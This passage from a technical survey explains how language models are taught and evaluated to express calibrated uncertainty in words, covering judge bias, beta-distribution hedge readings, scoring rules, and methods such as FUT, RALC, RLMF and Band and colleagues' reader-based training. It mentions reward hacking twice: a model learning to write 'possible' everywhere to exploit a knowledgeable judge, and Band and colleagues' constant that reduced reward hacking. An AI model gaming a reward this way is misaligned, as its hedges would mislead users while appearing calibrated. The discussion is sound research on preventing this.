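A more serious problem is that a judge may know whether the claim is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this knowledge affects how a model reads someone else's hedge. They used sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that...", with 14 hedges, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Some sentences ended with a claim nobody could check, such as that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. Others ended with a well-known fact or a false version of it, such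 as that Mercury or Mars is the nearest planet to the sun. A correct answer depends only on the hedge, so it should be the same for Mercury and Mars.

Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same number for that hedge in sentences nobody could check. Always giving the most common number for each hedge would score 27.6. The 94 people who rated those sentences averaged 17.6, and seven of the ten models scored significantly higher, including Gemini at 25.4 and GPT-4 at 24.4. When the sentences contained checkable facts, the models' scores fell by 4.3 points on average, while a new group of 89 people scored only 0.9 points lower than the first group.

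The models' errors depended on whether the statement was true. On average, the six best models estimated the speaker's belief as 7 points less probable when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. A second set of 400 statements gave similar results, with gaps of 6 to 17 points for nine of the ten models. These models date from 2024, so a developer should repeat the test on any newer judge.

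### Why a knowledgeable judge is dangerous

Suppose a model writes "possible" on every claim, and half the claims are true. People who can't check the claims infer 45% each time. A simulated reader with a 50-point gap infers 70% for the true claims and 20% for the false ones. Their Brier scores are:

$$\text{people: } \tfrac12(0.55^2+0.45^2)\approx 0.25 \qquad \text{simulated reader: } \tfrac12(0.30^2+0.20^2)\approx 0.07$$

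The wording of the answers contains no information about which claims are true. The simulated reader supplies all of it, yet the answers get a perfect score for separating true claims from false ones. A model trained on this score could learn to write "possible" everywhere.

The average gap of 7 points would do less damage but would still matter. If every claim is hedged with "likely" and half of the claims are true, people who infer 73% have a Brier score of 0.303, compared with 0.269 for the simulated reader. The difference of 0.034 is more than twice the improvement from replacing one hedge with three in the earlier example of 200 answers.

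A judge that believes the same falsehoods as the model causes the opposite problem. If the model correctly hedges a false claim that the judge believes, the judge infers more confidence from the hedge than people would. Hedging then appears to have barely lowered the reader's trust, so the model gets too little credit for it.

One remedy is to hide the facts from the judge, for example by replacing "Mercury" with "planet X" before asking how sure the writer sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses statements that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home", when it builds the lexicon it later uses to rewrite answers. But hiding the subject also hides the base rates and severity that affect real readers. A judge should know about as much as someone who would ask the question. For example, the judge should know roughly how common a side effect is, but not whether this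 answer is correct.

A small predictor is less prone to this problem. DistilRoBERTa encodes far fewer facts, and the models that wrote its training sentences had the correct answers, so it had little chance to learn that false claims get lower ratings. A developer can test any surrogate by changing a true claim to a false one, keeping the hedge, and checking that the predicted reading moves no more than people's readings do.

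### A hedge as a distribution

Models also vary less in their readings than people do. Belem and colleagues found that the models' answers for each hedge clustered on a few numbers. A model could agree with the group better than a typical person does partly because it keeps giving the most common answer. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor guide to how much human readers disagree.

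Wang and colleagues represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities rather than a single number. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" can both average about 50%, but readings of "maybe" vary much more. For phrases in medical reports, they based the distributions on a survey of 142 radiologists. For "possibly", 17.6% of the radiologists chose a range of 10–25% and 16.9% chose 25–75%, while a few chose 0–5% or 75–90%.

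To turn such answers into a curve, they fit a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the readings have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the matching curve has:

$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1,\qquad \alpha=m(\alpha+\beta)$$

The sum $\alpha+\beta$ is the concentration, which rises as readers agree more closely. It is about 5.5 for a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 18 points, and about 26 for a mean of 78% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

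This curve can't have two peaks inside the scale, so it misrepresents words that readers interpret in two distinct ways. In the earlier example, half of readers take "possible" to mean 10% and half take it to mean 50%, but the fitted curve puts about a third of readers between 20% and 40%, where there are none. For such words, a developer should store the individual readings.

### When agreement matters more than the average

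The earlier formula for readers' average Brier score follows from treating each reading as a random draw from such a distribution. Let $X$ be the probability that a randomly chosen reader infers from the phrase, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Let $A$ be 1 if the claim is true, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 if it is false. Assume that readers have only the phrase to go on, so that $X$ doesn't depend on $A$. The expected Brier score is then:

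$$\begin{aligned}
E[(X-A)^2] &= p\,E[(1-X)^2]+(1-p)\,E[X^2]\\
&= p-2pm+E[X^2]\\
&= p-2pm+m^2+v\\
&= p(1-p)+(m-p)^2+v
\end{aligned}$$

The third line uses $E[X^2]=m^2+v$. The first term of the result is the same for every phrase, so a phrase's extra loss is $(m-p)^2+v$. The calculation assumes that the judge's reading does not depend on $A$, which is false for a judge that recognizes false claims.

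Suppose a model has to choose between two invented phrases for claims that are true 72% of the time:

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reading | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Error of the average, $(m-p)^2$ | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| Disagreement, $v$ | 0.0324 | 0.0064 |
| Extra loss | 0.033 | 0.010 |

Phrase A is closer on average, but its extra loss is more than three times as large. Phrase B is better for claims that are true more than about 58% of the time, but a surrogate reader that predicts only the average would favor phrase A for the 72% claims.

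With real phrases too, a hedge whose average is off can work better than one whose average is right, if readers agree on it more closely. For a claim with a 40% chance of being true, "about even" has an extra loss of 0.011 and "might happen" has 0.031. In Kucharski's quiz, "might happen" averaged 40%, but its standard deviation was almost 18 points. "About even" averaged 10 points too high, but readers' answers varied much less. When two phrases have similar spreads, the one whose average is closer to the claim's probability has the lower extra loss. For a claim with a 72% chance of being true, "likely" has an extra loss of 0.011 and "very good chance" has 0.015.

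Squared error is not always the right measure of harm, though. Suppose readers will act on any claim they judge at least 45% likely. Roughly two in five would wrongly act on the 40% claim if the hedge were "might happen", and nearly all would if it were "about even". When a shared error could push most readers across an important threshold, the developer should look at the share who would act wrongly as well as the Brier score.

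Whether to reward agreement among readers is also disputed. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* argues that a wrong answer is more misleading when readers agree that it sounds confident. Its measure, faithfulness divergence, treats the distribution of readings as a prior belief, updates it on whether the claim was true, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration. It averages about 0.43 for invented phrase A and 0.58 for B (lower is better), the opposite of the Brier score's ranking.

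The measure is informative about confident errors, but it would be a bad training target because it approaches zero, its best value, for a phrase that some readers take to mean 0% and all the others take to mean 100%. The paper describes the measure as a diagnostic tool and says it is not a proper scoring rule or a training objective.

### Collecting readings that preserve disagreement

For a Brier score, a surrogate reader needs to predict only the mean and variance of readers' ratings for each sentence. A small predictor like the one Tao and colleagues built could do this with a second output, trained on individual ratings instead of averages.

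The ratings must keep their natural spread. If readings follow a bell curve, discarding those more than one standard deviation from the mean removes about 71% of the variance. Phrase A's extra loss would then appear to be 0.010 instead of 0.033, and its disadvantage against phrase B would shrink from 0.023 to 0.004. Removing careless raters entirely is safer than discarding unusual answers. Belem and colleagues dropped participants whose ranking of the hedges had almost no relation to the group's, which excluded 5 of 99 people in one experiment and 10 of 99 in the other. Someone who consistently reads every hedge as 15 points stronger than average would pass this check.

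Five ratings are too few to measure how much readers' ratings of a single sentence vary. The estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 35%, compared with about 10% for 50 ratings. A developer with a limited budget could collect 50 ratings for each of a few hundred sentences that vary the hedge, subject and length, and use the predictor to estimate ratings for other sentences. The test sentences should include hedges and subjects absent from training, because a model learning to hedge will soon write phrases that no rater has seen.

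## Training on hedged examples and rewriting answers

The most direct way to teach a model to hedge is to train it on its own answers with hedges added. A developer estimates how confident the model is in each answer, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and picks a hedge that readers take to mean the corrected probability. The developer can then finetune the model on the hedged answers, or leave the model unchanged and have an editor, usually a second model, rewrite each answer before the user sees it.

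### One question, step by step

In an invented example, a developer asks a model 20 times who designed the Calder Point lighthouse, and 18 of the answers name Ellen Marsh. The model's raw confidence in Marsh is therefore 90%.

To find out what 90% is worth, the developer asks the model 1,000 questions with known answers and groups them by raw confidence:

| Raw confidence | Questions | Right | Corrected confidence |
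|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 96 (48%) | 48% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 112 (56%) | 58% |
| 90% | 200 | 144 (72%) | 72% |
| 100% | 200 | 176 (88%) | 88% |

The last column comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting correction that never falls as raw confidence rises. The 70% and 80% groups are out of order, so the regression pools them and gives both 58%. The Marsh answer gets 72%, with a standard error of about 3 points.

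Next, the developer looks for a hedge that conveys 72%. In Kucharski's quiz, "likely" averaged 73%, so the hedged answer becomes "The designer was likely Ellen Marsh." The developer can use that sentence as a training example or show it directly to the user. Without the correction, the developer would have wanted a hedge near 90% and chosen "almost certain", which readers take to mean 94%. Readers would then have overestimated the accuracy of such answers by 22 percentage points.

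The correction fixes the average for each group but doesn't distinguish between answers within a group. In the bottom row, the model answered each question the same way every time and was still wrong on 24 of 200 questions. All 200 answers now get a hedge that conveys 88%, so readers can't tell which 24 are wrong.

### Finetuning on corrected confidence

Two systems from 2022 contained most of these steps. In their GPT-3 experiment, Lin and colleagues based the target for each answer on the model's average score on that type of arithmetic problem, so easy and hard problems of the same type got the same target. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a separate calibrator to predict the probability that a chatbot's answer was right, and the chatbot then added a matching hedge.

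Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, set a separate target for every answer. They showed Google's Gemini 1.0 each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If those probabilities were 0.54 and 0.06 for the lighthouse answer, the confidence would be 0.90, and the developer would need one extra query instead of 19.

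They corrected these figures by isotonic regression, using 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and 1,000 from another. Then they chose a hedge for each answer from a table based on a survey of readers. An answer with a corrected confidence of 72% would get "I believe", "probably" or "probable", the table's phrases for 63% to 74%. They limited the number of examples at each level, which kept the most common levels from dominating the training data. Removing wrong answers made no significant difference, so they left them in.

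After finetuning, both sizes of Gemini that Chaudhry and colleagues tried produced well-calibrated hedges on new questions from the same datasets. The method had already failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, before the finetuning stage. Gemini judged its own answers there so inaccurately that correcting those judgments didn't help enough, and the researchers left the dataset out of the finetuning.

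A model extracted each hedge, which was then converted back to a probability with the same table that had been used to choose the hedges, taking the middle of each range. No people read the hedges. The middle of the range for "likely" is about 80%, but readers infer 73%, so hedges that are perfectly calibrated by the table can still mislead people.

### Where to put the hedge

Chaudhry and colleagues also compared hedges placed before, inside and after the answer, and hedges after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. A language model writes from left to right, so in "It was probably Ellen Marsh" it writes "probably" before the name. If it then writes a name it rarely gives, "probably" expresses too much confidence. A hedge at the end can depend on the name already written and can't influence which name the model writes.

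A later experiment in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* found the opposite. For all three models tested, hedges within the answer matched the model's confidence better than a separate sentence at the end, such as "It is very likely." One proposed reason is that natural phrasing is easier to learn. The two experiments used different models and measured different kinds of calibration, so a developer should try both positions.

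### Finetuning without known answers

That second experiment tested Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which leaves out the correction. FUT needs only a set of questions and the model itself. It is meant to improve faithful calibration, not factual calibration.

For each of 5,654 questions about people and creative works, the researchers sampled ten answers and added a hedge to each according to how many of the other nine agreed with it. Suppose nine of the ten lighthouse answers name Marsh and one names someone else. Each Marsh answer matches eight of the other nine (89%) and gets "very likely", while the remaining answer matches none and gets "impossible". Training on all ten teaches the model to hedge its rare answers as well as its most common one, while still giving each about as often as before.

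FUT with woven hedges raised the open model OLMo 2 13B's cMFG, the faithfulness score from the audit of untrained models, from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions of the same kind. A prompt that asked for hedges reached 0.58. The gain carried over to two other trivia datasets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset and the position of the hedge. Creating the training data took 15 hours and finetuning about 2.5 hours on a single high-end chip.

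A score of 0.78 is just above the 0.75 that a constant 50% would earn. FUT's hedges are more useful than a constant 50% because they vary with the model's confidence, but the confidence they express still differs from the model's by an average of 22 points.

About 34% of the woven answers called the model's own answer "impossible", and another 20% "almost impossible". If a user asks who directed a film and the model replies that it is impossible that a certain person did, the user will take this as a denial, not as a low-confidence guess. "Impossible" also overstates the evidence. If none of nine other samples agrees with an answer, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will is 1 in 11, or 9%. "I don't know, but one guess is..." would be clearer.

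The researchers also swapped in a different set of hedges, such as "maybe" and "good chance", and the score rose slightly, to 0.80. They changed the judge's examples to match the new hedges, so the result shows that a model can learn whichever vocabulary it is given, but not that readers would understand both equally well.

Tao and colleagues proposed a variant in which stronger models write the hedged responses. They measure how much the base model's sampled answers differ in meaning, convert this into one of five confidence levels, and have models such as GPT-5 write a response at that level. They then finetune the base model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The finetuned model is meant to hedge without a special prompt. The wording should be more varied than FUT's, but the stronger model has to keep the base model's answer, or the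 hedge would express the base model's confidence in the stronger model's claim.

### Steering the model's internal state

Steering changes how a model words its answers without finetuning it. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat how unsure a model sounds as a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while writing. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for confident answers from the average for hedged ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model writes should make it sound less sure, and subtracting it should make it sound surer.

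A developer could adjust the steering strength for each answer. For the lighthouse answer, they would increase it until readers inferred about 72% from the wording. Choosing the right strength still requires a corrected confidence estimate and data on readers, so steering replaces only the last step. It also requires access to the model's internals. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that steering relies on probes defined in advance, which makes it hard to extend to new settings.

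### Rewriting with retrieved hedges

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC) edits a model's answers without changing the model. It works with several kinds of confidence estimate, including agreement between sampled answers.

RALC represents confidence as a beta distribution, the curve with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used earlier to describe readers' interpretations. With 18 of 20 answers naming Marsh, the curve has $\alpha = 18$ and $\beta = 2$, and its mean is 0.90. RALC corrects the mean $\mu$ by Platt scaling:

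$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\cdot\text{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(\mu)=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit, and $w$ and $b$ are two numbers fitted to questions with known answers. If $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.15$, a mean of 0.90 becomes 0.72. The concentration, $\alpha+\beta$, stays at 20, so the corrected curve has $\alpha=14.4$ and $\beta=5.6$.

RALC then searches a lexicon that gives each hedge its own beta curve. It shortlists the 30 hedges whose means are closest to 0.72 and ranks them by Wasserstein distance, the average distance one curve's probability would have to move to form the other. An editor model receives the five top-ranked hedges and rewrites the original answer.

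Of the two invented phrases from the discussion of surrogate readers, A has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.18, and B has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their distances from the corrected curve are about 0.07 and 0.06, so RALC ranks B first, as the Brier score did.

The match between the two kinds of spread is partly accidental, though. The concentration of a hedge's curve describes how closely readers agree, while the concentration of the answer's curve is the number of samples. If the developer took 100 samples instead of 20, RALC would favor hedges on which readers agree much more closely, even though the readers hadn't changed.

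### What RALC achieved

The researchers tested five open models on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and TruthfulQA. They fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, using a version of ECE that takes account of the whole distribution of readings. The table averages the results over the five models, using agreement between samples as the confidence estimate:

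| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Asking the models to hedge helped much less than RALC did. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a hedging prompt reduced ECE from 0.43 to 0.39, while RALC reduced it to 0.25.

Much of the remaining error came from putting the numbers into words. The corrected probabilities had an average ECE of 0.06, compared with about 0.15 for the rewritten sentences. Rewriting largely preserved the order of the confidence levels, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between the corrected confidence and the confidence the sentences conveyed.

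Three small models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, made up RALC's panel and produced all of these readings. They had also supplied the readings for the lexicon, so a hedge they misread would look correct in both places. All three were also among the five models whose answers RALC rewrote. The results show that one group of models can write hedges that an overlapping group decodes, which is a necessary check on the editing but gives little evidence about human readers.

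### Faithfulness Divergence

Faithfulness Divergence, RALC's measure of how much the truth would surprise readers, has a simple formula. With $a$ equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, it is:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}\Bigl(\text{Beta}(\alpha+a,\;\beta+1-a)\;\Big\|\;\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\Bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution changes. Lower values are better. Assuming readings of the lighthouse answer follow the corrected curve, FD is 0.19 if Marsh was the designer and 1.24 if she wasn't.

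When readers agree fairly closely, FD depends almost entirely on the mean reading $m$:

$$\text{FD}\approx\frac{1-m}{2m}\ \text{ if true}, \qquad \text{FD}\approx\frac{m}{2(1-m)}\ \text{ if false}$$

If claims with mean reading $m$ are true with probability $m$, the average is $\frac{1-m}{2}+\frac{m}{2}=\frac12$ for any $m$. Perfectly calibrated hedges therefore score about 0.5, even if the model uses the same hedge for every answer. When RALC used agreement between samples as the signal, its final scores were all between 0.46 and 0.56, down from between 0.58 and 2.27. The drop is good evidence that the answers no longer sounded overconfident to the model readers, but it doesn't show whether the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is a better measure of that.

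The formula gives another reason not to train a model on FD. For claims that are true 72% of the time, average FD is lowest when readers infer a probability of about 62%, so training would push the model to express too much doubt.

FD got worse in a few cases with weaker confidence signals. For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, it rose from 0.58 to 1.33 when RALC relied on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. That model's answers were already close to calibrated by this measure, so there was little room to improve and a poor signal could make them worse.

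### Training the number first

RLMF, a system from Liu and colleagues, trains a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then turns the scores into hedges. They first used ordinary finetuning on 1,800 examples to teach the format, then reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions. For each question, the model writes 32 responses, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward.

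Write $c_i$ for the score the model gives sentence $i$, $g_i$ for its intrinsic confidence in that sentence (estimated from repeated samples), $\bar c$ for the average score and $a$ for whether the answer is right. The reward is:

$$R = 12\Bigl[1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-g_i)^2\Bigr] + \bigl[1-(\bar c-a)^2\bigr] + a + 3\,r_{\text{strict}} + 3\,r_{\text{soft}}$$

The first term rewards faithful scores, the second factual calibration and the third a correct answer. The last two terms reward the right format.

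The weights matter a great deal for readers. The lighthouse answer has an intrinsic confidence of 0.90, and answers like it are right 72% of the time. The first two terms are highest, on average, when the model writes:

$$c=\frac{12\times0.90+0.72}{13}\approx 0.89$$

The reward thus teaches the model to report its overconfidence accurately and barely corrects it.

The "metacognitive feedback" in the system's name is an additional signal. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and the trainer compares this with the share of sentences whose scores really are within 0.10 of intrinsic confidence:

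$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies that advantage by $1+Z$, where $Z$ measures how accurately the model judged its own faithfulness. A response that beats the average by 0.4 counts as 0.8 if that judgment was perfect, and as 0.4 if it was completely wrong. Training doesn't adjust responses that are less faithful than average in this way.

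### What RLMF achieved

Liu and colleagues trained on questions about obscure people and works and tested on ten datasets, including science, mathematics and hallucination detection. Their score is a revised cMFG that doesn't penalize a model for having a narrow range of intrinsic confidence. The comparison includes FUT and the best-known prompting method, *MetaFaith*. The table shows averages over the ten datasets:

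| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same training without $Z$ | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numeric scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, after rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rise from 0.60 to 0.84 means the average gap between stated and intrinsic confidence shrank from 40 points to 16. Unlike FUT and the prompt in this comparison, RLMF also clearly beats the 0.75 from always stating 50% confidence. Training on three other datasets instead gave scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of questions.

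It is less clear how much the self-judgments contribute. They made a large difference for Qwen3 8B, but for Llama the gain was 0.07. Changing the formula for $Z$ moved Llama's score more than that. Llama scored 0.77 with the plain difference in place of the squared one, 0.62 with the difference raised to the power of three-quarters, and 0.74 with the square root. The scores don't change steadily as the power falls, which suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs.

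### From score to hedge

For the second stage, Liu and colleagues sorted hedges into 5-point bands by average human ratings from two sources, including the dataset of Tao and colleagues. An editor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the original answer, a description of the audience and, for each sentence, 20 hedges chosen at random from the right band. It then rewrites the answer using hedges that fit. Offering only five hedges per band lowered the faithfulness score from 0.82 to 0.77.

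Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the sentences and rated how confident they sounded, so it could have been rating the hedges by the same interpretation it used to write them. However, results were similar when Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Mini did the rewriting.

Three graduate students who work with language models read some of the rewritten answers, comparing RLMF's with FUT's on 120 examples, with three answers from each system per example. With ties counted as half a win, RLMF's win rate was 98% for both variety and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context.

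The instructions defined a helpful answer as one that helps users decide how much to rely on it. But they also told raters to ignore correctness, and raters never estimated the probability that an answer was right. An answer could therefore sound natural and seem helpful even if its hedges conveyed 90% confidence in claims that are true 72% of the time. The ratings are strong evidence that RLMF's hedges read better than FUT's, but they don't show whether readers' confidence in the answers is calibrated.

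### Choosing between the routes

The table follows the lighthouse answer, which has a raw confidence of about 90% and a 72% chance of being right, through each method:

| Method | Confidence the hedge should convey | Setup | Extra work for each answer | Who read the hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 72% | Known answers and finetuning | None | Nobody; a fixed table |
| FUT | 89% | Sampling and finetuning | None | GPT-5 |
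| RALC | 72% | Known answers and a lexicon | 19 more samples, grouping and a rewrite | Three small models |
| RLMF | 89% | Finetuning, then reinforcement learning on six chips | One rewrite | A model; three people for style |

The second column shows the difference that matters most to readers. FUT and RLMF would both describe the answer as roughly "very likely", which readers take to mean about 85%, so they would trust it 13 points too much. The other two methods are designed to match the hedge to the answer's actual chance of being correct, and their remaining errors come from the confidence estimate and the lexicon.

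Finetuning takes the least compute to run, because the model learns to predict its own consistency and no longer needs to be sampled. RALC needs more than 20 model calls per answer, so it best suits a small number of important questions, or cases where the developer can't change the model.

Finetuning on a fixed list of hedges also makes a model repetitive. FUT's answers tend to begin "It is quite likely that" or "It is somewhat doubtful that", and the pattern is worse in long answers. An editor that chooses from many hedges avoids this, but RLMF groups hedges by their average rating alone. It could therefore put "might happen", which readers interpret very differently, in the same band around 40% as a phrase they agree on. A developer should remove the hedges whose ratings vary most from the editor's list.

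Faithful wording seems to carry over to new tasks more easily than a correction for overconfidence does. Llama, trained with RLMF on one dataset, scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on all ten. Overconfidence varies by subject, so a correction fitted to one can be wrong for another. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, the models whose answers RALC rewrote were overconfident by 18 points on MMLU and by 33 on the other two datasets. A correction fitted on MMLU reduced ECE on SQuAD 2.0 by 31%, compared with 59% for one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself.

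Finetuning can also make answers less accurate. FUT caused only small losses on trivia in its own tests, but when Liu and colleagues reran it on Qwen3 8B and tested all ten datasets, accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, perhaps because training on one-sentence trivia answers hurt the model on tasks that require reasoning. RLMF's reward for correct answers probably helped it avoid such a loss. Rewriting answers doesn't affect the model's knowledge, but an editor can still change a claim by mistake, so the developer has to check that the facts stay the same.

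A developer can combine the strengths of these methods by correcting RLMF's scores before the editor sees them. The model would still write 0.89 for the lighthouse answer. A correction fitted to a few hundred known answers in the same subject would lower this to 0.72, and the editor would write "likely" instead of "very likely". A new subject would require a new set of known answers but no further reinforcement learning.

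## Training with a simulated reader

In the methods described so far, a developer chooses a hedge for each level of confidence and uses a table to predict how readers will interpret it. The developer can instead let the model choose the wording and reward it based on what a reader infers. During training, the model writes an answer, a simulated reader infers a probability from it, and a program scores that probability against the truth. The model learns to use wordings that lead the reader to good estimates more often.

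### Scoring the reader's estimate

Take the log score as the reward, so that the model earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what turned out to be the case. Suppose the model's answers to some kind of question are right 60% of the time. If the reader hears its wording as 90%, the model earns ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for each right answer and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for each wrong one. The average is:

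$$0.6\ln 0.9+0.4\ln 0.1\approx -0.98$$

The same calculation for other wordings gives:

| Reader hears | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.98 | −1.85 |

The best wording is the one the reader interprets as 60%. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence or which hedge it uses, so it corrects overconfidence and poor wording together. It also penalizes large errors far more than small ones. For example, wording the reader interprets as 70% lowers the reward by only 0.02 per answer.

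Other systems use similar scores without a simulated reader. *Rewarding Doubt* and Damani et al. score the confidence number that the model gives, while RLMF (Liu et al.) mostly rewards agreement with the model's own confidence. *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to put confidence scores in long answers, found that a log-based reward worked better than linear or quadratic ones. It attributes this partly to the log score being proper, but squared error is also proper, so the log score's steeper penalty for confident errors is the more likely reason.

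### Calibration defined by the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues built the fullest version of this method in 2024. They wanted to calibrate whole paragraphs, which contain many claims and have no single confidence level, so they evaluated each paragraph by what a reader could do with it.

Suppose someone asks a model for a paragraph about the Calder Point lighthouse and later needs to know who designed it. Using the paragraph, they make a forecast, such as 70% for Ellen Marsh and 30% for somebody else. Band and colleagues call the model linguistically calibrated for that reader if such forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version, this means that when the reader's top answer gets probability $\beta$, it is right with probability $\beta$:

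$$\Pr\bigl(\text{top answer is right}\mid \text{its forecast probability is }\beta\bigr)=\beta$$

The definition always refers to a particular reader, so a paragraph could inform one person well and mislead another who interprets "I believe" differently.

Calibration of this kind is enough for some decisions. Suppose the reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer, nothing for a right answer, and 0.3 points for saying "I don't know". A calibrated reader should answer whenever the forecast chance of error is below 30%. Band and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that no other cutoff does better on average, and that the reader can work out the average loss in advance.

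### Starting data made from summaries

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model that seldom expressed doubt. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen wordings that a model already produces sometimes, so they began with ordinary finetuning, using a method they call summary distillation.

The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and turned each into a request for a paragraph. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2, a larger model, then summarized the eight in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs gave the same answer, for example, the summary might give that answer a 75% chance of being correct. Finetuning Llama on these summaries taught it to write such paragraphs in one attempt.

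This stage makes no use of the correct answers, so correcting overconfidence is left to the reward.

### A reader in two parts

The reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 770,000 in total. To build a simulated reader for these paragraphs, Band and colleagues had Claude 2 read paragraphs for 20,000 other questions and forecast the answers, with instructions to ignore its background knowledge. They then trained two small models to imitate Claude 2.

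The simulated reader first lists every answer that the paragraph offers to the question, then takes each answer in turn and gives it a probability. This avoids having to assign a probability to each of the endless possible answers to an open question.

But because the second model judges each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give two rival answers 90% each would earn −0.11 whichever was right. The reward therefore includes a normalizing penalty. With $f(y)$ for the probability on the correct answer $y$, it is:

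$$R=\ln f(y)-\lambda\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_{y'}f(y')\Bigr|+C$$

Both $\lambda$ and $C$ are 5. The constant $C$ is the same for every paragraph, and Band and colleagues report that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

The penalty makes inflating the probabilities lower the reward whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Multiplying every probability by some $Z>1$ raises the log score by $\ln Z$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda(Z-1)$, which is larger because $\ln Z$ is smaller than $Z-1$. The two answers at 90% add up to 1.8, so their reward falls from −0.11 to −4.11 before adding $C$.

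The penalty also has a side effect for anyone who wants ordinary hedges. Suppose the designer is Marsh with a 60% chance and a rival, Doyle, with a 40% chance. An answer that the paragraph doesn't mention gets probability zero, which Band and colleagues clip to 0.0001. If the surrogate reads each paragraph literally, the rewards without $C$ are:

| Paragraph | Marsh is right | Doyle is right | Average |
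|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly Marsh | 0 | −9.21 | −3.68 |
| Marsh, 60%, with no rival named | −2.51 | −11.21 | −5.99 |
| Marsh, 60%, or Doyle, 40% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |

Hedging a lone answer scores worse than stating it as certain, because the missing 40% of the probability incurs a penalty, so the model has to name the alternatives. The trained model did this when asked about a book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, giving *Treasure Island* 75%, two other novels 15% and 5%, and "another book" 5%. A developer who wants short answers like "The designer was likely Ellen Marsh" should score only whether that one claim is true.

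### The cost of staying close to the starting model

A second penalty discourages the model from drifting far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. It is meant to stop the model from finding strange text that the surrogate reader misjudges. Band and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the logarithm of the ratio between the paragraph's probability under the current model and its probability under the model before reinforcement learning.

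*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) leaves this penalty out of its own training of a forecasting model, because the penalty trades forecast quality against closeness to the starting model. The size of the trade-off is easy to work out. For two wordings $w$ and $w'$ that are otherwise alike, with average rewards $R$ and $R'$, the policy that maximizes the total satisfies:

$$\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(w')}=\frac{\pi_0(w)}{\pi_0(w')}\;e^{(R-R')/0.1}$$

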